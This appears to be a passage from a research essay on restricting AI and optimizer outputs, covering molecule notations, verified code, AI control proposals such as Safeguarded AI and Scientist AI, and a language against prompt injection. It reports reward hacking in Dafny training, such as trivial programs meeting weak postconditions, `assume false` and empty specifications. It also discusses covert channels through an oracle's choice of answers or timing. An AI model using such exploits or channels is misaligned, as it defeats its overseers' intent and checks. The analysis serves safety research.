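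Other researchers have seen the same pattern. *PROFIS*, a method for designing molecules aimed at a particular biological target, produced strained or oversized rings, unstable arrangements of atoms and broken aromatic systems when it used SELFIES. Aromatic rings, such as benzene, are common in drugs. SMILES can mark their atoms with lowercase letters, but SELFIES must alternate single and double bonds around the ring, and one mistake changes the chemistry. *Bidirectional reinforcement learning neural network for constrained molecular design* also reports that SELFIES models matched their training data less closely, which it attributes partly to tokens that mean different things in different places.

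DeepSMILES is a compromise that prevents many bracket and ring errors but still allows invalid strings. In *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations*, 54.2 percent of predictions were valid with DeepSMILES, compared with 43.5 percent with SMILES. The valid predictions were about equally similar to the right answer, scoring 0.66 with DeepSMILES and 0.67 with SMILES.

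### Large language models and repair

In *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4 ten examples and then asked it to write the molecule that matched a text description.

| GPT-4 with ten examples | SMILES | SELFIES |
|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 89.9% | 100% |
| Exactly the right molecule | 28.0% | 17.9% |
| Structural similarity to the right molecule (1 is identical) | 0.74 | 0.54 |

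GPT-4 found the right molecule far more often with SMILES than with SELFIES, even though a tenth of its SMILES answers were invalid. The researchers reached 100 percent validity with SELFIES only by deleting any symbols that weren't in the SELFIES alphabet.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notation because, as Tao and colleagues point out, GPT-4 had almost certainly seen much more SMILES than SELFIES during training. They also cite a 2021 study by Skinnider and colleagues, which found that a model needs considerably more SELFIES strings than SMILES strings to reach the same quality. The designer of a new restricted language faces both problems, since there may be no existing text in it.

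In Tao and colleagues' solution, the model writes SMILES, and a program called SmiSelf uses SELFIES only to repair the invalid strings. SmiSelf reads an invalid string as well as it can, converts it to SELFIES and converts the result back to SMILES. They report that this makes every output valid while maintaining or improving the other measures. Asking a language model to make the repairs worked less well. When GPT-3.5 corrected its own invalid answers, validity rose from 88.7 to 96.7 percent, but a measure of overlap with the correct strings fell from 0.79 to 0.74.

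Park, Song and Lee (2025), in *ChemFixer*, trained a network to repair invalid molecules. They argue that discarding these molecules loses promising candidates, which seems to contradict Skinnider. Both could be right in different settings. An output with an extra parenthesis is probably close to correct and worth repairing if the user wants one particular molecule. But when a model is sampling thousands of molecules to match a collection, drawing another takes almost no work, and the invalid ones are more likely to be bad guesses.

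### BioMatrix: one design, two notations

Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *BioMatrix*. They trained a language model on both notations, along with proteins and scientific text, then tested a SMILES version and a SELFIES version on the same tasks. These results are for the larger model, with 4 billion parameters.

| Task | SMILES | SELFIES |
|---|---|---|
| Generate valid drug-like molecules | 98.3% | 99.8% |
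| Write the molecule with a given chemical name | 92.8% | 83.1% |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 77.9% | 69.1% |
| Write the molecule that fits a text description | 65.1% | 64.0% |
| Include a required number of atoms | 27.7% | 2.6% |
| Include a required number of bonds | 11.0% | 0.6% |
| Include required functional groups | 27.1% | 0.5% |
| Make a molecule more drug-like | 81% | 93% |
| Reduce a molecule's effect on hERG, a channel in heart cells | 71% | 94% |

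SELFIES was slightly better at producing valid molecules and much better at some kinds of optimization. It was worse at predicting reactions and failed almost completely when the prompt specified what the molecule had to contain.

Pei and colleagues attribute this failure to the rules that guarantee validity. To include six carbons in a SMILES string, a model can write six carbon symbols. In SELFIES, six `[C]` tokens may give only five carbons, because a `[C]` after a branch token is read as the branch's length. SELFIES also attaches double and triple bonds to other tokens, which makes the bonds harder to count, and it can split a benzene ring across separate parts of a string.

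I doubt this fully explains scores close to zero. The larger SELFIES model did worse than the smaller one on all three tasks, scoring 2.6 percent on atoms compared with 6.8 percent, while the SMILES version improved with size. The larger SELFIES model also did nearly as well as the SMILES version at writing molecules from text descriptions. Something may have gone wrong in the training for these three tasks.

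The optimization results need a similar adjustment. In the drug-likeness task, 87 percent of the SMILES outputs were valid and 81 percent succeeded, so 93 percent of the valid ones succeeded. The figure for SELFIES is 94 percent. Discarding invalid SMILES strings and trying again would remove nearly all of the difference, and would take only about 1.15 tries per valid molecule. On the hERG task, 95 percent of valid SELFIES outputs succeeded, compared with 84 percent for SMILES, so SELFIES seems to have helped there in some way besides ensuring validity. On a separate drug-likeness benchmark, SMILES was ahead by two percentage points.

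### Two ways to enforce the same rule

A parser can reject every invalid SMILES string before scoring, so SMILES with a parser is as sound a restriction as SELFIES. Skinnider's results suggest that it can be better to enforce a restriction by letting a model write in a familiar notation and rejecting the errors than by inventing a notation in which errors are impossible. SafeStan also uses a familiar notation and rejects the errors.

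Skinnider's results don't support letting invalid outputs reach the scorer. The models imitated a collection of molecules, and invalid strings were usually mistakes to which the models assigned low probability. A likelihood hack can raise the reward, so training may make it more probable, and low probability would then no longer help identify it.

Most of the evidence from molecule notations has little bearing on adversarial optimizers, meaning ones that gain by breaking the rule. An optimizer gains nothing from an invalid SMILES string, and most of these tests measured how well a model followed examples or instructions. Research on whether chemists can make a molecule is more relevant, because an optimizer can gain by passing an imperfect check of whether they can.

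### Molecules that come with a recipe

A valid molecule may be impossible to make in practice. According to *Navigating Route Latent Space for Synthesizable Molecular Design* (2026), a large fraction of the molecules that unrestricted optimizers produce have this problem.

One way to avoid molecules that are hard to make is to estimate the difficulty and include it in the score, or use it as a filter afterward. Another is to build every molecule from purchasable ingredients using known types of reaction, which also provides a recipe for each one. *A Genetic Algorithm for Navigating Synthesizable Molecular Spaces* (2025) uses 196,907 ingredients and 91 reaction templates, each of which describes how one or two molecules change in a reaction. The ingredients form about 19 billion pairs. Each template fits only some of these pairs, but the product of one reaction can be used in another.

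*Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation* (2025) compares the two remedies. The researchers trained one generator to improve both a molecule's predicted binding to a protein and its synthetic accessibility score, a common estimate of how easy it is to make. It had the best average accessibility score, but its molecules did poorly in AiZynthFinder, a program that searches for ways to make them, compared with those from generators that built molecules from reactions. A generator trained without the accessibility score failed completely.

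The generator had thus learned to produce molecules that looked easy to make according to the score. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) similarly warns that such scores can be unreliable, particularly for molecules unlike the ones used to develop them. An optimizer seeking high scores is likely to move toward such molecules. The test somewhat favors the restricted generators, though, because AiZynthFinder also uses reaction templates and a list of available ingredients. Its failure to find a route doesn't prove that none exists.

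The restriction seems to cost little in the quality of the best molecules:

- *Efficient and Programmable Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2025) reports a top score of 0.9326 on a benchmark based on the cancer drug cobimetinib, compared with 0.93 for an unrestricted method. On a second benchmark, based on osimertinib, an unrestricted method did slightly better, with a top score of 0.95.
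- *PGFS++* (2026) performed about as well as REINVENT4, a widely used unrestricted optimizer, on drug-likeness and on predicted binding to a protein.
- In *SynTwins* (2025), restricted versions of two optimizers scored slightly lower than the originals.

These comparisons probably understate the advantage of restriction, because they give unrestricted methods full credit for molecules that nobody can make. They also rely on scores computed by software, so they don't show whether the best restricted molecules would make drugs as good as the best unrestricted ones would.

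Searching the restricted space can take much longer. The restricted optimizers in *SynTwins* replaced each proposed molecule with a similar one that had a recipe. Different proposals often led to the same replacement, which slowed the search. *LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (2026) notes that exploring large reaction networks without guidance requires massive computation and many evaluations. Its method uses a language model to choose a small set of promising reactions for each molecule. The number of evaluations may matter more than the computation if each one is a laboratory test.

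A recipe also doesn't guarantee that a chemist can make the molecule, because a reaction that fits a template may still fail in practice. *PGFS++* therefore estimates the plausibility of each step and multiplies the estimates. If each of three steps has a 90 percent chance of working, the recipe has a 73 percent chance.

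## Which exploits remain when every output is valid

An optimizer that must supply a recipe with every molecule can still score well with a recipe that fails in the laboratory. This is a *residual exploit*, a way that remains, after a restriction is in force, to score well while defeating the designers' intent. Some residual exploits exist because the specification omits part of the intent, and others because the software enforces less than the theorem guarantees. An optimizer can also misuse its choice among valid outputs, and the constraint itself can change what a model writes.

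### Programs that meet a weak specification

Dafny is a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets the conditions written alongside it. One kind of condition, a *postcondition*, states what must be true of the result. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs and used the verifier's verdict as the reward, with partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification.

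The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read the model's programs for five of those tasks and found that it had often earned the reward without solving the problem.

In one task, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero. The model's program set the result to 0 and stopped, and the verifier correctly accepted it. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. The file already contained a helper function with the formula, *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1, and the model just called it.

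The first program is useless, but the second gives the right answer, and a sensible programmer might have written the same line. The second program counts as an exploit only because the training was meant to teach the model to work out algorithms. A stronger postcondition would fix the first task but not the second, because the second task's complete specification is the formula.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts, but Tan's next step, filtering the tasks, gives a rough idea. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task on how faithfully its specification matched the written problem, how much the specification gave away and how hard the task was. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the first run's collection passed, though some of the others may have failed only because they were too easy. In a new run on filtered tasks from several collections, the held-out reward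 peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end.

A later run used a model with 30 billion parameters and allowed four attempts per task, with the verifier's error messages as feedback. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4 to 31.1 percent. (The thesis's abstract gives the starting point as 9.7 percent, which matches the smaller model's final score.)

That run also penalized programs that changed the specification or used statements such as `assume false`, which makes the verifier treat a contradiction as true, so it can then prove anything. Removing the statement from the language would help here, but better postconditions wouldn't.

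### When the optimizer writes the specification

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the reverse task of writing a specification for a working Dafny program. A verifier alone is a poor test of these specifications, because the postcondition `ensures true` always passes without constraining the result.

The researchers therefore test whether a specification rejects wrong answers. They run the program, record its output and replace it with plausible wrong answers. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list returns 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and the wrong answers might be 3, 14 and 100. The postcondition "at least as large as every number in the list" rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. With "and is itself in the list" added, it rejects all three.

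A specification earns 0.05 if the software can extract it, 0.15 more if it compiles and 0.30 more if the verifier proves that the program meets it. Only a verified specification can earn the remaining 0.50, which depends on the share of wrong answers it rejects. `ensures true` would therefore earn 0.50, while a thoughtful specification that the verifier failed to prove would earn 0.20.

Huang and colleagues added two safeguards. A model gets no credit if it uses `assume` or changes the program, and none if it writes an empty condition such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. With `requires false`, the guarantee applies only to inputs that cannot exist.

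The tests can't replace the verifier either. When the researchers trained a small model without the reward for verification, its specifications rejected 29 percent of the wrong answers, up from 22 percent. But the share that passed verification fell from 4.4 percent to below the 1.7 percent measured before reinforcement learning. A specification that rejects every answer, including the right one, would get a perfect score on these tests.

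Existing specifications can be just as weak. In one example, a program searches a list for a name and reports whether it found the name. The dataset's specification requires only that the name be in the list if the program reports success, so a program that always reports failure would satisfy it. This specification rejected 2 of 8 wrong answers, while the specification from the SpecRL model rejected all 8.

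A designer could use the same tests to screen tasks like Tan's before training, wherever a trusted solution exists. The specification "at least zero" would accept any wrong answer that isn't negative. But the method measures how closely a specification describes what a program does, so if the program has a bug, the best-scoring specification will describe the bug. It also depends on about a dozen tests per program. On the main benchmark, the specifications from the largest SpecRL model still rejected only 24 percent of the wrong answers.

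### Where the software is weaker than the theorem

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026), a blog post, disputes the common assumption that formally verified work must be good. One reason for caution is that a theorem describes an idealized system, while the optimizer interacts with real software. Karwowski and colleagues proved that no program in their safe statistical language can inflate its likelihood, but they also name several places where the software might not satisfy this guarantee.

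An optimizer can still exploit numerical overflow when every output is valid. Standard computer arithmetic can't represent numbers above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ and treats larger results as infinite. A program's probabilities may therefore add up to 1 mathematically but not when computed.

An optimizer can also exploit errors in approximate inference. In the coin-flip runs, the software estimated each likelihood by simulation, so some programs scored too high by luck. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats and an optimizer picks the highest score among 1,000 equally good programs, the winner's score will be about 0.32 nats too high on average. That is four times what a program gains by learning the bias of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. Running a new simulation for the winner would remove the luck, but not an error that recurs in every run.

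A more extreme case is the regression program that earned 1,842 by adding its squared errors to its score. Its exact likelihood is infinite, because the errors grow without limit as the slope changes. The software reported a finite number only because it tried a limited range of slopes. SafeStan would have rejected this program, but it shows that an approximate score may have little to do with the quantity in the theorem.

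Python programs can alter their own objects while running, so the model that receives the score may differ from the one SafePyMC inspected.

Translation creates another possible exploit. In the training run with the SafeStan check, a program that failed to translate from PyMC into Stan would have skipped the check and kept its reward. An optimizer could learn to write such programs, but none appeared in this run. Of the 4,800 programs, 250 failed to run as PyMC, and the software translated all the others. The simplest fix is to give no reward to programs that can't be checked. Even a successful translation leaves some risk, because the check applies to the translation while the reward is for the original program.

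Karwowski and colleagues describe overflow and failures of inference as open risks but don't report an optimizer exploiting either. All of these gaps are easier to close than a gap in the specification, because the designer at least knows what the software is supposed to do.

### What a choice among valid answers can carry

Even with a complete check and no bugs, an optimizer can choose among the valid outputs. A choice among *k* outputs can convey up to log₂ *k* bits of information. In the earlier example of five random bits, 17 strings were valid, so the choice could convey up to log₂ 17, or about 4.1, bits.

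A hundred answers, each chosen from a list of 17, can carry 409 bits, enough for about 50 characters of ordinary text. One six-digit number can carry about 20 bits.

A valid output can still be false or useless. In one of the earlier tests, more than a quarter of the valid function calls were wrong. An optimizer can also exploit the choice among valid outputs. For example, the models trained under a grammar learned to write uninformative text because it had a high likelihood.

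Some proposals for safe AI rely on making this choice very small by restricting an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, to a short list of answers. A short list limits how much the oracle can communicate, but not how much harm a wrong answer can do. "Which of these two approved drugs should we study first?" and "Is this reactor safe to switch on?" both have one-bit answers, but a wrong answer to the first might waste time, while a wrong answer to the second could kill people. The number of answers therefore matters less than whether people could tolerate acting on the worst one.

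The list also has to cover everything an observer can see. If a reply can arrive at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, its timing can carry about 10 more bits. Releasing every reply at a fixed time closes this channel.

In a stricter design, people choose a theorem in advance, the AI submits a proof, and a checker reports only whether the proof is valid. If the checker is sound, the report "proved" can't be false. The AI can still withhold a proof, so a failure could mean that the theorem is false, that it is too hard to prove, or that the AI chose not to prove it.

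Few important decisions depend on a theorem that somebody already knows how to state. Letting the AI suggest theorems would make the system more useful, but it would also give the AI a much wider choice of what to communicate.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes *proof-carrying output*, in which an AI returns an answer with a proof that a machine can check. This could exclude false answers to formally stated questions. But if several answers have proofs, the AI still chooses which one people see.

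### The wording of a constraint can change the answer

A constraint can also influence a model without the designer intending it. In a JSON object, each value comes after a name, called a key. When a decoder forces a model to write a particular key, that key becomes part of the text the model continues.

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) measured this effect with seven models and two sets of math problems. Each reply had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Le changed only the name of the reasoning field, from `steps` to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

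| Correct answers | Neutral key | Instruction in the key | Instruction in the key and the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grade-school math | 81.3% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, grade-school math | 60.5% | 48.4% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school math | 79.5% | 76.3% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, harder math | 41.8% | 24.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, harder math | 38.4% | 34.2% | 34.6% |

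On grade-school math, the longer key helped five models and hurt two, and all seven 95 percent confidence intervals exclude zero. The evidence is weaker on the harder problems, where the intervals exclude zero for only two models, and the key hurt both.

The last four rows of the table show where the longer key clearly did harm. In the middle column, the prompt still described a field called `steps`, while the decoder forced the model to write the longer key. Using the longer wording in the prompt too more than made up for the loss in three of the four cases, which suggests that much of the harm came from the mismatch rather than from the instruction itself.

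Alpay and Senturk's theorem that equivalent grammars produce identical masks doesn't apply here, because renaming a field changes the texts that the grammar allows. Le proves that an instruction that helps without a mask will also help with one if its benefit is large compared with the mask's effect on the model. But this condition is demanding, since the benefit has to exceed 20 percentage points if the mask causes a divergence of 0.02 nats with each key. For smaller benefits, a designer has to test the wording of a format just as they would test the wording of a prompt.

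### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers who discover an exploit usually try to block it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, argued that a series of such patches is likely to fail. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalize this, it switches to cocaine. When they penalize every drug on the official list, it starts to design a new one. When they extend the penalty to all drugs, it considers paying people to administer heroin instead.

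Each new plan resembles the last because whatever made the blocked option attractive usually makes similar options attractive too. The argument requires three conditions:

- The AI searches for options that serve its goal.
- The range of options is too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbors of a bad one.
- The designers can't say exactly what they value.

Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because, if the center is banned, no other square is almost the center. Chess is much richer, but it fails the third because its rules define exactly which positions are wins.

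SpecRL's ban on empty postconditions is the kind of patch the argument is about. If the software only looks for phrases such as `ensures true`, a model could write `ensures m == m`, which is equally empty. This would earn 0.50, more than an honest attempt that fails verification. A list of banned phrases can't cover every empty postcondition, though the tests with wrong answers do reward stronger postconditions.

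The safe statistical language is different, because its soundness proof covers every program built from the permitted constructions. The language allows a wide range of programs, but the property proved about them is exact, which makes this case more like chess. The optimizer has no slightly different likelihood hack to try next. The Arbital article similarly recommends that AIs choose from approved categories of strategy instead of from everything that isn't on a blacklist.

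The same argument applies to whatever the specification leaves out. Suppose an optimizer has already seen the three coin flips on which its program will be scored. It can write a program that assigns probability 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven. The probabilities add up to 1, and the program obeys every rule of the safe language. It earns 0 nats, the highest score a valid program can get, but it has memorized the data and learned nothing about the coin.

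The formal version of Karwowski and colleagues' experiment prevents memorization by scoring each program on data that the program's author hasn't seen, but the coin-flip training runs used the likelihood of the training data as the reward. Once a sound restriction rules out likelihood hacking, memorization may well be the nearest unblocked strategy, and a designer has to block it in some other way.

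Even so, the restriction greatly reduces how much an exploit can gain in this case. Memorizing three flips gains 2.1 nats over treating the coin as fair, while the likelihood hacks reached the cap of 20 nats and would have gone higher without it. With continuous data, the gain isn't limited in this way. A narrow bell curve centered on a memorized measurement has a very high density there, and with a standard deviation of one millionth it would score 12.9 nats per measurement.

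### How much harder constraints make exploitation

A reader commenting on the Arbital article agreed that maximizing a goal minus a few ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", but doubted that anyone would build such a system. The rewards used by Tan and by Huang and colleagues both include such penalties, though for much narrower tasks.

Constraints can be useful without ruling out every exploit. Suppose an AI's goal is to make at most a million paper clips, within a year and for under $10,000, rather than as many as possible. It gains nothing from a plan to make trillions, and it can't use a plan that takes decades. Some harmful plan may still satisfy every limit, but it will probably be harder to find and carry out. If such a plan is beyond the system's abilities, the gap in the specification does no harm for now.

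Adding constraints lowers the risk of selecting an exploit, but a large enough search can cancel the gain. In the earlier example, a search over 1,000 candidates had a 63 percent chance of selecting an exploit that the monitor missed. As a rough illustration, if three constraints each block 90 percent of the remaining exploits, the risk for the same search falls to about 0.1 percent, but a search over a million candidates brings it back to 63 percent.

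If the constraints tend to miss the same exploits, they also protect the smaller search less than this.

Tighter limits also hinder legitimate work. An AI limited to one minute has little time for an elaborate scheme, but it also can't finish a job that takes an hour.

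## Whether the intent can be specified for open-ended AI work

The restrictions described so far apply to outputs that a checker can read, such as a statistical program or a function call. When an AI runs a power grid or carries out a research project, the results that matter mostly happen afterward, outside the computer, so a specification for such work has to include some description of the world.

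### A gatekeeper for actions in the world

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes writing such specifications and proving that AI systems meet them. It is the thesis behind a research program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder.

Dalrymple objects that current safety testing covers too little. An evaluation tests a model on a finite set of questions, and a good result reveals little about questions outside the set. He wants a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below an agreed limit for every starting condition in an infinite family.

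The plan has the three components described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper that Dalrymple wrote with Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate, a proof that the AI satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

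For a power grid, the model might describe how voltages respond to switching at any demand within a certain range. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout in the next hour. Other AI systems would help write the model and the specification, and human experts would audit both. An AI would also search for the proof, but the proof would count only if a simple, formally verified checker accepted it, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found it.

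Dalrymple describes two ways to use the verifier. During training, *probabilistic shielding* removes the actions that the verifier would reject, which is action masking with a much more complex mask. During operation, a fast verifier can check decisions as the system makes them, and a backup policy takes over when verification fails.

If the verifier is sound, both restrict the certified risk but not the harm itself. Because small risks add up over many actions, a useful certificate has to cover a whole period of operation.

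The revised thesis also accepts weaker evidence than the original, in which the verifier was supposed to compute sound bounds. The verifier may now also use estimates that are only guaranteed to become correct as computation increases without limit, as long as the method includes adversarial training. Relying on such estimates is a form of policing, because they can be wrong at any point and a violation could get through.

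ARIA's *Funded projects*, as of September 2026, lists the program's budget as £59 million. The theory teams are supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Several of their projects have closed, and others are still running. The second technical area in the original plan was machine learning, which included training AI systems that provably satisfy their specifications. The second area is now applications, with the stated aim of using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. Funding is open for cybersecurity, where the system to be modeled is mostly software.

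### An AI that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a different design, a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and takes no actions. One part generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop the design.

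Limiting an AI to answering questions, as with an oracle, restricts what it can do. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate were too high. This second use is a form of checking, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

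Keeping several theories makes the estimate more cautious. Suppose the leading theory has a 90 percent probability, and under it a proposed action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm. A rival theory has the other 10 percent, and under it the chance is 20 percent. The weighted average is about 2.1 percent, so a guardrail with a 1 percent limit blocks the action. A guardrail that used only the leading theory would have allowed it.

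The theories themselves may need to be restricted. If the AI is scored on how likely its theories make the observations, and it can write those theories in an ordinary statistical language, it can inflate the likelihood in the ways that Karwowski and colleagues cataloged. Their safe language could plausibly be part of such a system, but it can't guarantee that a theory is true.

A guardrail of this kind doesn't need a formal definition of harm, because people could ask about harm in ordinary language. It then depends on the AI understanding "harm" as they do, which no proof covers.

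### Defining harm

Dalrymple attempts a formal definition. His example limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing. Damage that a storm would have caused anyway therefore doesn't count against a grid controller.

Someone must also decide what "nothing" means. If it means leaving every switch on the grid in its current position, a blackout would probably soon follow, so the specification would permit many blackouts that the controller itself caused. If it means returning control to the previous system, the designers need a model of that system too.

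A limit on harm can also forbid actions that prevent far more harm than they cause. Suppose a vaccination campaign for a million people prevents 1,000 deaths and causes one. Under the limit, the one death counts in full, but preventing the other 1,000 earns no credit because those people would have died if the AI had done nothing. The campaign's risk is one in a million per person, so a limit of one in ten million would forbid it.

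These are reasons to write specifications carefully, and Dalrymple's program funds methods to help the people affected agree on which risks are acceptable. He sees a substantial risk that specifications won't reflect all of these people. But a verifier can't settle their disagreements, because it takes the specification as given.

### What a proof can't cover

Andrew Dickson made a more basic objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, so it can establish that a program has a property, but not that a physical machine will behave as its model predicts. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve human bodies and societies, which are far too complicated to model precisely enough. Even a good model would need accurate, current data about the world. Dickson also doubted that progress in AI would remove these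 obstacles soon enough to matter.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, answered criticism of this kind in 2025 by saying that the guarantees were never meant to be absolute. She argued that they hold relative to a model, and that a model for one application doesn't have to describe the whole world.

I think the better reply is in the technical plan, which lets a model leave quantities uncertain. If nobody knows the coefficient of friction between a robot's wheels and the floor, the model can use a range, such as 0.3 to 0.8, and the proof must then work for every value in it. The guarantee holds as long as the true value is within the range. But wider ranges make proofs harder, and with wide enough ranges the only action anyone can prove safe may be to stand still. Dalrymple also wants monitors that compare incoming sensor data with the model and raise an alarm when the two diverge.

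None of this helps with an effect that nobody thought to include in the world model. Such omissions leave exploits, just as gaps in a postcondition do, and an AI that searches thousands of certified plans for the highest score will tend to find them.

The two sides disagree less than it may seem about what is feasible now. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications exclude problems that lack a solid scientific basis or are too sensitive to initial conditions, which rules out much of what Dickson had in mind. They still disagree about whether success in narrow fields would reduce the larger dangers. Dalrymple's argument that it would is partly strategic. If AI with quantitative guarantees could deliver more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI, and could make more powerful systems safe to use within 15 years, he expects rival developers could rationally agree to use nothing else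 in the meantime. This argument depends on a simplified model of the rivals' incentives, and that model is much harder to verify than a power grid.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Software escapes some of Dickson's objection because a program's behavior is already symbolic. Software is also where the evidence has changed most since he wrote. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. This project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

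The specifications came from existing tests. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic turned these tests, which cover only the inputs tried, into theorems that the program exits normally on any input, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them.

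EconoTimes gives the conditions:

- The proofs cover 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do.
- The input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The program must be single-threaded, compiled for RISC-V processors and *static*, meaning that it includes all the library code it uses.
- The proofs assume a model of how Linux behaves and a fixed amount of memory.

Within those limits, the result is far stronger than a test. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian technology news site, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that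 fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the proof applies to the repaired version.

OpenNET notes that the work leaves out problems caused by multiple threads, code loaded while a program runs, and malfunctioning hardware. The hardware exclusion is a small-scale example of Dickson's point.

Other groups have reported similar work. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions, with over three million lines of proof. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86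 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a much more widely used family of processors whose instructions are harder to model. All three projects verify compiled code, so a bug in the compiler can't invalidate the result.

### What cheaper proofs change

If proofs were easy to produce, restricting an optimizer's outputs could exclude far fewer good programs. Because of Rice's theorem, a checker that works alone has to reject some good programs. If the optimizer must submit a proof with its program, the checker only has to confirm the proof, and it can accept any program for which the optimizer can find one.

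The 109 Stan models with custom observation rules, which SafeStan's syntax check has to reject, are obvious candidates for proofs. An AI could submit each model with a proof that its likelihood sums to 1 over all possible data. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it is probably no harder than proving properties of 18,000 machine instructions.

"Doesn't crash" was easy to specify because nearly everyone wants it of nearly every program, and the fuzz tests already expressed it. But a library that returned the wrong answer every time would pass. The project went further in places. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, matches the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the behavior of CPython, the standard implementation. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million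 random programs in both, and 99.95 percent gave the same result. OpenNET reports that the discrepancies were known edge cases. The test was still necessary because a proof can only show that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python, and that description may be wrong.

Keles's central objection in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) is that although nobody has to review a machine-checked proof, people do have to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the result. Experts used to review a few famous projects this closely, and even those had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and the number of people able to review it has surely not kept pace. He would like people to stop using the phrase "formally verified" and say which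 properties of which program have been proved.

He also thinks some software has no single notion of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engineer can state what the engine must do, but there is no formula for a good seat. The engineer can still prove some things about the seat without specifying comfort, such as that it never slides while the car is moving.

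Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, so their view is unsurprising. But the 123 libraries support it, since the researchers chose a property that needed almost no new specification.

### Specifying only where information may go

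One promising approach for AI agents specifies only which information may influence what, without trying to describe good behavior. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs that apply to every program written in it.

Their main target is *prompt injection*, in which an agent obeys an instruction hidden in something it was only supposed to read. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the invoice contains the text "send the money to this account instead". A detector could look for such sentences, but attackers would find new wordings. LLMbda instead tracks where information came from, regardless of its wording.

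Every value in the language can be labeled *untrusted*, *secret*, both or neither. Anything computed from a labeled value gets the same labels. The invoice is untrusted, so if the agent puts it into a conversation with a language model, the model's replies are untrusted as well. A payment tool can then refuse any recipient with that label. A program can keep the label off the main conversation by *forking* it, reading the invoice in the copy and then discarding the copy. Any value the program brings back from the copy keeps its label.

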